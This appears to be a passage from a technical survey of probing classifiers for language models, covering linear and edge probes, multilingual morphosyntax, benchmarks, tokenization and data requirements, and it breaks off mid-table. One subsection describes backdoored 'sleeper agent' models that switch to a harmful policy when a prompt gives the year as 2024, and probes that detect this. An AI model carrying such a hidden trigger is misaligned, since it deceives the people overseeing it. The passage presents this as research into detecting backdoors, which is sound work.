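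The models' weights did not change during this experiment, so the improvement came from the text in the prompt. The low score on the plain question had underestimated what the models could do. But the higher score measures how well a model uses an explanation and doesn't show that the model applies the same rule when it predicts ordinary text.

Other researchers have asked models to draw syntax trees. A model that draws both trees for the telescope sentence has distinguished two structures that share one string, which no comparison of string probabilities could show. A new sentence would be a better test, because textbooks have often discussed this one and others like it, and a model could repeat a published analysis. A correct tree for a new sentence would show that the model can work out the structure when asked, but not whether it had already computed that structure while processing the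 sentence or did so only in response to the request.

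## Probing classifiers and the range of tasks they cover

Probing classifiers can test about as wide a range of properties as written questions to a chat model, but their results don't depend on how well the model handles questions.

According to *Probing Classifiers*, researchers probably first trained such classifiers on word vectors that did not depend on context. Classifiers soon became the usual probing method. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 studies from 2015 to August 2023 that probed language models for linguistic knowledge, and found that 74% used classifiers.

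### How a classifier learns the number of "Dogs"

In the notation of *Probing Classifiers*, the original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat y$, and $f_l(x)$ is its representation of the input at layer $l$. The probing classifier $g$ maps that representation to a predicted label $\hat z$:

$$g: f_l(x)\mapsto \hat z$$

The researcher trains $g$ on a probing dataset, $\mathcal D_P=\{x^{(i)},z^{(i)}\}$, which pairs each input with its correct label. The original model $f$ stays frozen, because training it too might rearrange its vectors to suit the task, and the result would then no longer describe the original model.

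Many researchers use a linear classifier. For each possible label $k$, it multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(z=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot f_l(x)+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot f_l(x)+b_j)}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constants $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct labels:

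$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\bigl(z^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)}\bigr)$$

With only two labels, a single score is enough. If $h$ is the vector for "Dogs", the probability of "plural" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

For BERT-base, $w$ has 768 weights. For simplicity, suppose instead that the vector for "Dogs" is (0.5, 2) and that the classifier has weights (−1, 2) and constant −1. The score is −0.5 + 4 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92 for "plural". Since "plural" is correct, this example adds 0.08 to the total loss. If the label had been "singular", it would have added 2.58.

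After each example, a basic training procedure changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(z-p)\,h$$

where $z$ is 1 for "plural" and 0 for "singular", and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights barely move when the prediction is nearly right.

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) covers 247 tasks, including English noun number. Each task uses 2,000 words in their sentences for training, 200 for checking progress and 200 for the final test, with no word in more than one set. If "dogs" is in the test set, the classifier was not trained on any vector for "dogs". It can label the word correctly only if the word's vector resembles those of other plural nouns in a way the classifier has learned to detect. The score is the percentage of test words labelled correctly.

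"Dogs" is an easy case because its spelling shows that it is plural. "Sheep" is spelled the same in the singular and the plural, and in "The sheep near Rex sleep" only the verb shows that there are several. An encoder's vector for "sheep" could carry this information, but a decoder's could not, because the verb comes later. Acs and colleagues deliberately kept such ambiguous forms in their data.

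### Why almost any label will do

The label appears in the formula for $\Delta w$ only as a 1 or a 0, so the procedure is the same whether 1 stands for "verb", "city" or "sarcastic". It never compares one label with another, so the labels don't have to be consistent with each other as distances do. It also doesn't use the probability that the language model gives to a string, so the property doesn't have to affect how acceptable a string is.

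Probing classifiers avoid the problems that parts of speech and ambiguous sentences posed for behavioural probes. A researcher can label "bark" in "Dogs near Rex bark" as a verb and train the classifier on that label, without a second string for comparison. In "Mary saw the man with the telescope", they can label "telescope" with the word it attaches to, "saw" or "man", as long as an earlier sentence makes the intended reading clear.

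The target can also be a number, such as how complex readers find a word. The probe is then a regression model, which outputs its score directly instead of turning it into a probability.

### Edge probing

By 2018, researchers were testing models for parts of speech, phrases and word senses, but with a different set-up for each. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a single format, edge probing, for eight kinds of task. The classifier receives one or two spans of text, each a word or several neighbouring words, and predicts a label for the single span or for the relation between the two.

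| Task | Spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "bark" | verb |
| Constituent | "near Rex" | prepositional phrase |
| Dependency | "Dogs" and its head, "bark" | subject |
| Entity type | "Disney" | organisation |
| Semantic role | "pushed" and "Mary", in "Mary pushed John" | agent |
| Semantic proto-role | the same | aware of what she is doing, among others |
| Coreference | "Obama" and "the former president" | same person |
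| Relation | "Mary" and "work", in "Mary is walking to work" | entity and destination |

The classifier reduces each vector in a span to 256 numbers, then averages them into one vector using learned weights. If there are two spans, it joins their vectors end to end. A small neural network turns the result into a separate probability for each label. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a pair of spans can have several correct proto-role labels at once.

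The classifier receives only the vectors inside the spans. If the spans are "Mary" and "pushed", it can use information about "John" only if the language model has already mixed that information into those two vectors. This makes the test more informative than one that averages the vectors of a whole sentence, where the evidence could come from any word.

However, the researcher has to supply the correct spans. The dependency task tests whether a classifier can tell from the vectors of "Dogs" and "bark" that "Dogs" is the subject, but the classifier doesn't have to discover that the two words are linked. A structural probe complements this because it finds the links but doesn't label them.

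Tenney and colleagues tested BERT, ELMo, the first GPT model and CoVe, a network trained on translation. To find out what context contributed, they also trained each classifier on the model's context-free word vectors. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-large.

| Task | Possible labels | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituent | 30 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
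| Dependency | 49 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity type | 18 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role | 66 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Semantic proto-role (one of two datasets) | 18 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 2 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | 2 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Relation | 19 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

The hard pronouns come from sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar alone doesn't show that "they" refers to the characters. The classifier for BERT-large did not score far above guessing, and its result was uncertain by about 6 points either way.

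Tenney and colleagues concluded that context mostly helped with syntax and much less with meaning. ELMo's scores support this fairly well. Context raised its constituent score by 15.4 points but its proto-role scores by less than 5, and it did not help with resolving hard pronouns. The relation task is an exception, with a gain of 22.1 points, but much of that task was easy. A word like "caused" often indicates the relation, and giving the context-free classifier the set of words in the sentence produced over 70% of the gain.

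Most of the useful context was also close by. Giving the context-free classifier two neighbouring words on each side closed 79% of its average gap with ELMo. But ELMo's score for dependency labels was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the scores of the classifiers with a narrow window fell rapidly with distance.

In a follow-up, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the same format to find out where in BERT each kind of information becomes available. They trained a series of classifiers, the first on the context-free vectors and each later one with access to one more layer. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the average layer at which the classifier starts to get an example right is roughly

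$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 improved a score by 10, 4 and 1 points, the average layer, weighted by improvement, would be (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The paper's title refers to the separate programs that engineers traditionally ran for these tasks, in much the same order. The order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", classifiers for early layers labelled "toronto" as a place, while those for later layers labelled it as an organisation, after it had been assigned the semantic role of the thing being smoked. Many examples also need little context. Classifiers got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the context-free vectors, so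 an early average may partly reflect easy examples.

### Word forms in 42 languages

Acs and colleagues took their labels from the word-level annotations in Universal Dependencies. Each task combines a language, a part of speech and a feature such as number or tense. For example, the tense label for "read" in "I read your letter yesterday" is "past". A behavioural probe could not compare the past and present forms here, because both are spelled "read".

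About 60% of the tasks have two possible labels, but the one for Hungarian noun case has 18. The researchers tested two encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. For comparison, they trained an LSTM from scratch on the same examples. It processed each sentence letter by letter, so its score estimates how much a network can learn from spelling and 2,000 labelled examples alone. The table gives the average accuracy across languages for some of the tasks.

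| Task | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | LSTM from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun number | 93.5% | 95.1% | 88.9% |
| Noun case | 88.8% | 91.4% | 78.9% |
| Noun gender | 87.2% | 88.6% | 78.9% |
| Gender of proper nouns | 75.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Verb number | 95.8% | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Verb tense | 91.7% | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| All 247 tasks | 90.4% | 91.8% | 85.0% |

An encoder's lead over the LSTM is better evidence of what it learned in pretraining than its score alone. Multilingual BERT scores 95.8% for verb number, but this is less than a point above the LSTM, so it is weak evidence of what BERT had already learned. The encoders score lower on case and gender, but they lead the LSTM by around 10 points, which is much harder to explain without knowledge from pretraining. Case and gender are hard in German, for example, because the noun itself rarely changes with case and the article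 before it is often ambiguous.

Acs and colleagues also measured how much the predictions depended on each part of the sentence. The word itself mattered most, and in 172 of the 247 tasks the words before it mattered more than the words after it. Neither encoder processes text in a fixed direction, so the researchers attribute the imbalance to the languages, most of which were Indo-European.

Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained one linear classifier per language to predict all the features of a word at once, instead of a separate classifier for each feature. The target for each word is a row of ones and zeros. For "Dogs", the entries for "noun" and "plural" would be 1 and those for "verb", "singular" and "past" would be 0. The rows ranged from 35 entries for Korean to 89 for Finnish.

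Shapiro and colleagues trained on just 800 sentences in each of seven languages, which took about a minute per classifier. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.83 for Turkish to 0.97. The Turkish sentences contained only a third as many words as the Spanish ones, and each language had a different set of labels, so, as they point out, the scores don't show that multilingual BERT represents Turkish worst.

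Probing classifiers trained on BERT's representations still recognised nouns well in six languages that were not used in training, but not adjectives. This suggests that BERT represents nouns in a similar way across languages. That similarity would be hard to detect with minimal pairs or with distances between words in a single sentence.

### Rebuilding phrase trees from labels

A classifier can recover a whole tree if a researcher can rewrite the tree as a list of labels. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* does this for the nested phrases of the Penn Treebank. For each pair of neighbouring words, one linear classifier predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both, and another predicts how much deeper or shallower in the tree that phrase is than the previous one. For "Dogs near Rex bark", the labels would be:

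| Neighbouring words | Smallest phrase containing both | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, near | noun phrase | one level below the sentence |
| near, Rex | prepositional phrase | one level deeper |
| Rex, bark | sentence | back at the top |

These labels determine how the tree branches, just as the distances between neighbouring words did in the structural approach. A third classifier adds one-word phrases, such as the verb phrase "bark".

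Trees rebuilt from the vectors of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, had an F1 score of 82.6, 31 points higher than trees rebuilt from a BERT with random weights. The paper then replaced two thirds of the words with other real words that occur in the same grammatical context, and trained and tested the classifiers on the resulting nonsense. The score fell to 72.8, so the classifiers got some help from meaning but could do most of the task without it. This is a fairer test of whether the models represent syntax than the Jabberwocky experiment, where the probes had trained only on normal text.

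In a related task, the two words can be further apart. The classifier receives the vectors of any two words in a sentence and predicts which of 28 types the smallest phrase containing both belongs to. With RoBERTa's vectors, it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% when given only the left word's vector and 40.8% when given only the right word's. Both vectors contribute, although the left word's alone is quite informative because English phrases tend to branch to the right.

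The paper also used the classifiers' weights to find out which of the numbers in the vectors matter. It added two penalties to the loss:

$$-\sum_j \log p(z_j\mid h_j)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages large weights, so the prediction draws on several numbers in the vector. For predicting whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, 20% to 30% of these numbers worked as well as all of them. A random selection worked nearly as well as the best selection, so the information is spread widely across the vectors.

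The classifiers only need linear boundaries between the labels, and the procedure that turns the labels into a tree supplies the rest of the structure. These results therefore don't show that the vectors have the geometry of a tree.

### 208 datasets and 59 models

By 2023, researchers had probed language models on hundreds of tasks, but mostly one model or one task at a time. Waldis and colleagues found 289 tasks and 161 models in the studies they reviewed. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, but they had tested only 23% of the models on part-of-speech tagging, the most common task.

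Their benchmark, Holmes, applies the same linear classifiers to 59 models and 208 English datasets, which cover 66 linguistic phenomena. One of their examples shows the range. "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air" can appear with five unrelated labels:

| Area | What the classifier predicts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | whether subject and verb agree | correct |
| Syntax | part of speech of "cucumber" | singular noun |
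| Semantics | semantic role of a phrase | direction |
| Reasoning | whether the sentence contains a negation | no negation |
| Discourse | role of the text in a larger argument | satellite, a part that supports another |

Holmes also includes BLiMP, treating each sentence of a minimal pair as a separate example labelled acceptable or unacceptable. When a label applies to a whole sentence, the classifier receives the average of that sentence's token vectors.

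All kinds of model did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three areas. Scores rose with size in T5 and Pythia, the two families that Waldis and colleagues examined in detail. Morphology and syntax scores rose markedly once models passed about 1 billion parameters in T5 and 0.5 billion in Pythia.

Encoders outperformed decoders by more than one might expect from how well decoders write. Waldis and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders won 52% of these comparisons and decoders 21%. Part-of-speech predictions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were still less reliable than those from BERT for very common words such as "the".

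Waldis and colleagues attribute this to decoders reading only from left to right, which makes a decoder's vector for "the" depend heavily on where the word comes in the sentence. This is plausible, but Holmes takes all its vectors from the last layer, which may also put decoders at a disadvantage. A decoder's last layer prepares the prediction of the next token, and studies that compare layers usually find the most grammatical information nearer the middle. Testing every layer would show how much of the gap is due to the choice of layer.

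Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, had mixed effects. On average it raised the winning rate by 10% for morphology, 5% for syntax and 4% for reasoning, and lowered it by 3% for semantics and 1% for discourse. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. The evidence for such a broad claim is thin, because the losses are small and the results differ a lot between models. For morphology, the chat version of Llama 2 lost 8% at 7 billion parameters and gained 24% at 70 billion. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones have had far more instruction tuning.

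Rankings from the classifiers were also almost unrelated to rankings from written questions about the same BLiMP tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 is perfect agreement). Most models scored below chance on the questions, so the low correlation reflects the questions more than the models' grammar.

### Truth, refusal and hidden behaviour

Probing classifiers can also test for properties that are not linguistic. To test whether a model's vectors distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher can label "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as false, and do the same for hundreds of other statements. The labels come from an atlas or an encyclopedia instead of a treebank. In a decoder, the natural vector to classify is that of the last token, because it is the only one that can depend on the whole statement.

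A behavioural probe can test some of the same knowledge by comparing the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The classifier also works on statements the model doesn't have to complete. But true statements about famous places are more common in training text than false ones, so the classifier may learn to detect familiarity instead of truth. Adding negated statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome", which is true but unusual, would help to separate truth from familiarity.

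The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the classifier's result as a starting point. It cites studies that then changed the model's vectors along the direction a probe had found, including Marks and Tegmark's 2024 work on true and false statements.

The review also describes work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) on refusal, where the label depends on the model's own behaviour. One group of prompts leads the model to refuse, and a matched group contains prompts it should answer. As in Li and Kim's classifier for grammaticality, the difference between the two groups' average vectors gives a direction, and where a new prompt's vector falls along it indicates how close the model is to refusing.

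MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In one case, the model behaves normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a harmful policy if it is 2024. The training data for the detector contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, added the answer "yes" or "no" themselves, and took the vector $h$ of the final token. The detector's direction and its score for a new prompt are

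$$u=\overline{h}_{\text{yes}}-\overline{h}_{\text{no}},\qquad \text{score}=h\cdot u$$

where the bars stand for averages. The scores separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Given one prompt of each kind, the one with the trigger would have the higher score more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the trigger moves the vectors so far that many different directions would separate the two groups. The result therefore doesn't require the model to represent its own behaviour as dangerous. Separating the groups is enough for detection, but it is much weaker evidence about what the direction means. A harmful tendency that nobody trained in deliberately might also be harder to separate.

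In all of these cases, the researcher decided in advance what to look for. *Probing Classifiers* mentions one attempt to relax this requirement, by Michael, Botha and Tenney in 2020. Their method still starts from a broad labelled property, but it then finds narrower groups within the vectors that help to predict that label. One group corresponded to persons, the kind of distinction a researcher would need for "Rex", and others corresponded to distinctions that standard datasets don't usually annotate.

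## What aligned annotated data requires

A probing classifier can learn almost any label, but it needs annotated text aligned with the model's vectors. People must agree on a fixed set of labels and apply them to text. The researcher must then decide which vector each label describes, and needs enough examples to train and test the classifier. These requirements are easy to meet when the label is whether an English noun is singular or plural, but for other properties any one of them can rule out a probing classifier.

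### Labels that people agree on

The noun-number labels "singular" and "plural" cover nearly every English noun, but annotators still need a rule for "scissors", which is plural in form but names one object. If half the annotators label it singular and half label it plural, the classifier gets contradictory targets for similar vectors, and its score falls for a reason unrelated to the language model.

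The percentage of cases on which two annotators agree can hide such problems when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators each call 10% of sentences sarcastic and agree on 90% of all sentences. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. When one of them calls a sentence sarcastic, the other agrees only half the time.

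Each label also needs enough examples. Acs and colleagues, in their 247 tasks, dropped any label that occurred fewer than 200 times in a language's treebanks and let no label be more than three times as common as another. Their Finnish noun case task covers only 12 of the language's 15 cases. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models and found that rare labels accounted for most of the errors. Comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms were among the labels classified worst. A high average score can therefore hide labels that the classifier barely learned.

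### One word, three tokens

Suppose a tokenizer cuts "narwhals" into "nar", "wh" and "als". In "The narwhals near Rex sleep", the word has one label, "plural", but the model computes three vectors for it at every layer. A researcher can use the first vector, the last or the average. In this invented example, a linear classifier gives the three vectors scores of −0.5, −0.5 and 4, and a positive score means "plural". The score of the average vector is the average of the scores:

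| Vector used | Score | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|
| First ("nar") | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Last ("als") | 4 | 0.98 |
| Average of all three | 1 | 0.73 |

With a decoder, the first vector can't work. "The narwhal near Rex sleeps" starts with the same tokens, "The" and "nar", so "nar" has the same vector in both sentences. Its label is "plural" in one and "singular" in the other, so no classifier can get both right.

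An encoder can pass information from "als" back to "nar", but not always reliably. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared these choices in nine languages. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural classifier on layer 6 of multilingual BERT.

| Task | First token | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0% | 90.7% | 88.1% |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
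| English verb form | 83.7% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| English part of speech | 95.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

The last token was a better choice than the first in 98% of Acs and colleagues' tasks. Finnish, for example, marks case with an ending, usually in the last token, so a researcher who used only first tokens would have concluded that the model barely represents Finnish case. Arabic is an exception, perhaps because modern Arabic often drops its case endings, which makes the preceding word a better clue. English scores vary less, partly because the tokenizer split only 14% of English words, compared with 67% of Finnish ones. The researchers recommend trying at least three ways of combining the tokens.

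Later work helps explain why the last token does well. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "cats", and found that the last piece got a vector similar to the whole word's. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this process in a 32-layer version of Llama 2. In the second layer, self-attention carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the rest of the layer combines the two.

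The process sometimes fails. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word. In the second case, a label for "advanced" would be attached to a vector that doesn't represent the word. The tokenizer normally keeps all their test words whole, so these results don't show how often the process fails for words like "narwhals".

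The choice of layer also matters, because in the earliest layers the last token's vector may describe only a fragment of the word. Across 12 models, those that encode word order by rotating vectors, as most recent models do, took between one and five layers to combine a word's tokens, while those with an older method took between five and ten.

Sometimes the boundaries of tokens and annotated words don't match at all. Universal Dependencies divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", each with its own labels, but a tokenizer may cut it into "don" and "'t". Neither token then corresponds to an annotated word. Diego-Simón and colleagues dropped sentences they could not align, along with any that contained web or email addresses. These filters removed 1,075 of the 16,622 sentences in an English treebank, or 6.5%. The loss is small, but it may mostly affect informal text. Ács, Kádár and Kornai avoided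 this loss by tokenizing each annotated word separately, which can give the model sequences of tokens that it rarely received in training.

### Words that come before the evidence

A decoder's vectors can't contain information from later words, because each layer $l$ computes the vector of token $i$ only from the vectors up to position $i$ in the layer below:

$$h_i^{(l)}=F_l\bigl(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\bigr)$$

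If a researcher labels the sense of "bank" in "The bank was covered in reeds" and "The bank was closed by regulators", a classifier could not distinguish the two senses from a decoder's vector for "bank", because that vector is identical in both sentences.

The researcher could attach the label to the last word instead, "reeds" or "regulators", because its vector can depend on the whole sentence. But the probe would then test whether a later vector carries the sense of an earlier word, and that information may not be useful to the model at that point. The researcher could also give the model the sentence twice and use the second "bank", which comes after all the evidence, although repeated text is unusual input.

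This restriction may explain part of the gap between encoders and decoders. Using the Polar Probe, Diego-Simón and colleagues found the right head and relation for 70.2% of words with BERT-large, 60.6% with Mistral-7B and 62.9% with Llama-2-7B. They did not test what caused the gap, and the models also differ in size and training data. They describe the two decoders' representations as depending on the whole sequence of tokens, which is true only of the last token's representation.

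### Spans, pairs and whole sentences

Some labels apply to several words at once, as "organisation" does to the name "Beats Music". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models build a representation of such a name in their early layers. If a probe reads only one vector, the label has to be paired with a single token. In a decoder, the name's last token is the natural choice, since the vector for "Beats" can't depend on "Music". Edge probing avoids this choice by learning how to weight the vectors in a span.

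A classifier of pairs needs examples of both related and unrelated pairs, but annotators mark only the few that are related. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs of words, and its 210 possible spans form 21,945 pairs. If the annotators worked through every sentence completely, the researcher can treat an unmarked pair as unrelated. Otherwise, some of the unmarked pairs used as negative examples will be related.

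Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022), in *Universal and Independent*, offer three ways to represent a whole sentence as a vector: the sum of the token vectors, their average, or the vector of the marker token that BERT adds at the start. The marker works in an encoder because its vector can depend on every word. In a decoder, a marker at the start would have the same vector for every sentence, so researchers usually use the last token or an average.

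Serikov and colleagues gave each sentence one label per grammatical category, taken from the word nearest the root of the syntax tree. "That too was stopped" gets the label "past" from "stopped". If we consider only nouns, "Dogs near Rex bark" gets "plural" from "Dogs", although "Rex" is singular. The classifier must work out from a single vector both which noun the label comes from and that noun's number, so a low score could mean that it failed at either.

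### How much data a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how many examples researchers need to compare two probing set-ups, such as the same task with vectors from two models. The researcher first measures the accuracy of each set-up, $R_1$ and $R_2$, on a small pilot dataset. The researcher then tries to collect enough data for each trained classifier's accuracy to come within half the difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the accuracy of the best possible classifier of its kind. If both do, more data should not change which set-up scores higher.

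A standard result from learning theory says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier chosen from a finite set $\mathcal F$ using $n$ examples is within $\sqrt{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$ of the best accuracy in the set. Setting this equal to half the difference gives

$$n=\frac{8\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{(R_1-R_2)^2}$$

With the values Zhu and colleagues chose for a linear classifier on 768 numbers, the numerator is about 384. A difference of 3.44 percentage points then requires about 325,000 training examples, and half that difference requires four times as many.

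These figures are best treated as a rule of thumb, because the paper undercounts the possible classifiers. It multiplies the number of weights, 769, by the $2^{32}$ values each can take. The weights vary independently, so the correct count is $(2^{32})^{769}$. This would raise the numerator to about 137,000 and the requirement to more than 100 million examples.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much data was enough in practice. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the test items that exactly one of the two classifiers got right. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of items that only the first and only the second got right, the statistic is

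$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that out of 200 test words, the number in each of Acs and colleagues' tasks, one classifier alone is right on 12 and the other alone on 6. The statistic is 36 / 18 = 2, so a difference of 3 percentage points could easily be chance. With 2,000 words and the same proportions, it would be 20.

Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from their test data to estimate how often the statistical test would detect a difference, and they required a rate of at least 80%. The test sets were a quarter the size of the training sets.

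| Comparison | Difference in pilots (percentage points) | Recommended training examples | Enough in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a version trained further on scrambled text | 9 to 15 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe, an older set of context-free word vectors | 1 to 5 | 158,000 to 4.6 million | 16,384 |
| Linear classifier and small neural network, both on BERT | 1 to 2 | 0.8 to 7.8 million | more than 65,536, if any |

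The recommended sizes were always large enough where there was a clear difference, but in the first two rows they were at least nine times as large as necessary. They also depended heavily on the pilot. In the last row, the two classifiers may be equally good, in which case no amount of data would separate them. The practical results are more useful for planning a dataset. A few thousand examples are enough to detect a large difference, while differences of a few points can require tens of thousands.

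### Which languages have labels

Universal Dependencies is the main source of grammatical labels for many languages, but it has large gaps. In May 2022, Serikov and colleagues went through its 289 repositories, which listed 172 languages. They found that 71 repositories contained no annotated files and 16 had no grammatical features for individual words. In some others, every feature had only one value, such as "plural" with no singular examples. The remaining data covered 104 languages and gave 1,927 probing tasks.

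Acs and colleagues set stricter requirements and ended up with 42 languages. They started from a release with 122 languages, 55 of which were covered by both models they tested. They then dropped Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Korean because of missing or incompatible annotation, and another 11 languages because they had too few examples. Slavic languages, which have large treebanks and many word endings, account for almost a third of the tasks.

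A shortage of annotated data can also be mistaken for a weakness in the model. In Serikov and colleagues' tests, multilingual BERT scored worst on Tupinambá and Akuntsu, two Brazilian languages with small treebanks. The model may represent these languages poorly, or the classifiers may have had too few examples.

### Labels written by programs

Automatic labelling can fill some of these gaps. Acs and colleagues added a Hungarian "silver standard" dataset, meaning that a program wrote the labels and people did not fully check them. They also ran Stanza, a widely used program for grammatical analysis, on their test words, and its labels matched the treebanks 91.4% of the time on average. The match was 94.2% for noun number but only 70.4% for the gender of proper nouns. Stanza would probably make fewer errors on ordinary text, because the researchers had balanced common and rare labels in the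 test words.

Even random errors limit the score that a classifier can get. With two possible labels, if a classifier is right with probability $a$ and the labels used for scoring are wrong with probability $e$, independently, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

A classifier that is right 95% of the time would score only 87% if 9% of the labels were wrong at random. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can raise the score. If the labelling program always marks "sheep" as singular, the classifier can learn the same mistake, and its wrong answers will be counted as correct.

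Researchers can now ask a large language model to label text according to any definition they can write down. This removes much of the cost of annotation, but the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the model being probed, especially if the two are related. The classifier could then score well by reproducing those mistakes. A hand-labelled test set, which can be far smaller than the training set, would reveal this.

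### Cases at the edge

A label for a whole conversation, such as whether the user became frustrated, seems to have no vector of its own. In a decoder, the last token's vector can depend on everything before it, so it can carry the label. The main problem is quantity, because 2,000 examples require 2,000 labelled conversations, while 2,000 labelled nouns may need only a few hundred sentences. The last vector may also no longer reflect frustration from the third turn if the user was satisfied by the tenth. Labelling each turn separately would solve this, but the property would then be frustration in a single turn, not in the whole conversation.

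If a property has no agreed answer, such as whether a joke is funny, more annotation won't produce one. A researcher can still predict how many of ten annotators laughed, or what a particular annotator thought. These targets are well defined, but a good score would show only that the vectors carry information about people's reactions, not that the model represents funniness.

Researchers can't train a probing classifier to find a property that nobody has defined, because no data is labelled for it. For example, if a model divides verbs into two kinds that no linguist has described, classifiers could get excellent scores on every existing dataset without revealing that division.

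### The data the other probes need

A structural probe needs much more complete annotation than a probing classifier. A researcher can train a classifier on one labelled noun per sentence, but the distances in a tree depend on every link. In a sentence of 20 words, 19 links determine the 190 distances between pairs of words. If an annotator attaches a five-word phrase to the wrong head, all 75 distances between those words and the other 15 can be wrong, whereas a wrong noun label affects only one example. Treebanks with complete trees are expensive, but researchers can reuse one for structural probes and many classifiers.

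A behavioural probe needs no training data and, if it scores whole sentences, almost no alignment. The word "narwhals" can be one token or three, because the probabilities of the pieces multiply to give the probability of the word. The researcher needs only enough pairs to measure a percentage, and with 1,000 pairs a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A fluent speaker can write pairs for a language without a treebank, although a pair takes more care to construct than a label. A behavioural probe may therefore be possible where structural probes and probing classifiers are not.

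### Tests without a trained classifier

Some methods avoid training a classifier. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) calls them indicator tasks and compares them with linear classifiers as checks on attempts to erase information from BERT's vectors. In one experiment, researchers tried to erase gender associations from the vectors of words such as "captain" and "lipstick". A classifier's accuracy at sorting the words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which is no better than guessing. But the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, so the vectors still held gender information in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

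Another indicator uses sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped". "Strolling" has a different grammatical form from the others, and "bumped" has a different meaning. The test finds which word's vector is least similar to the rest. The researchers used it to compare two ways of erasing grammatical features. One altered the vectors after each feature, and the other worked out all the changes first and then applied them together. These are the English results:

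| Measure | Before erasure | Altered after each feature | Altered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers' average F1 for grammatical features | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 |
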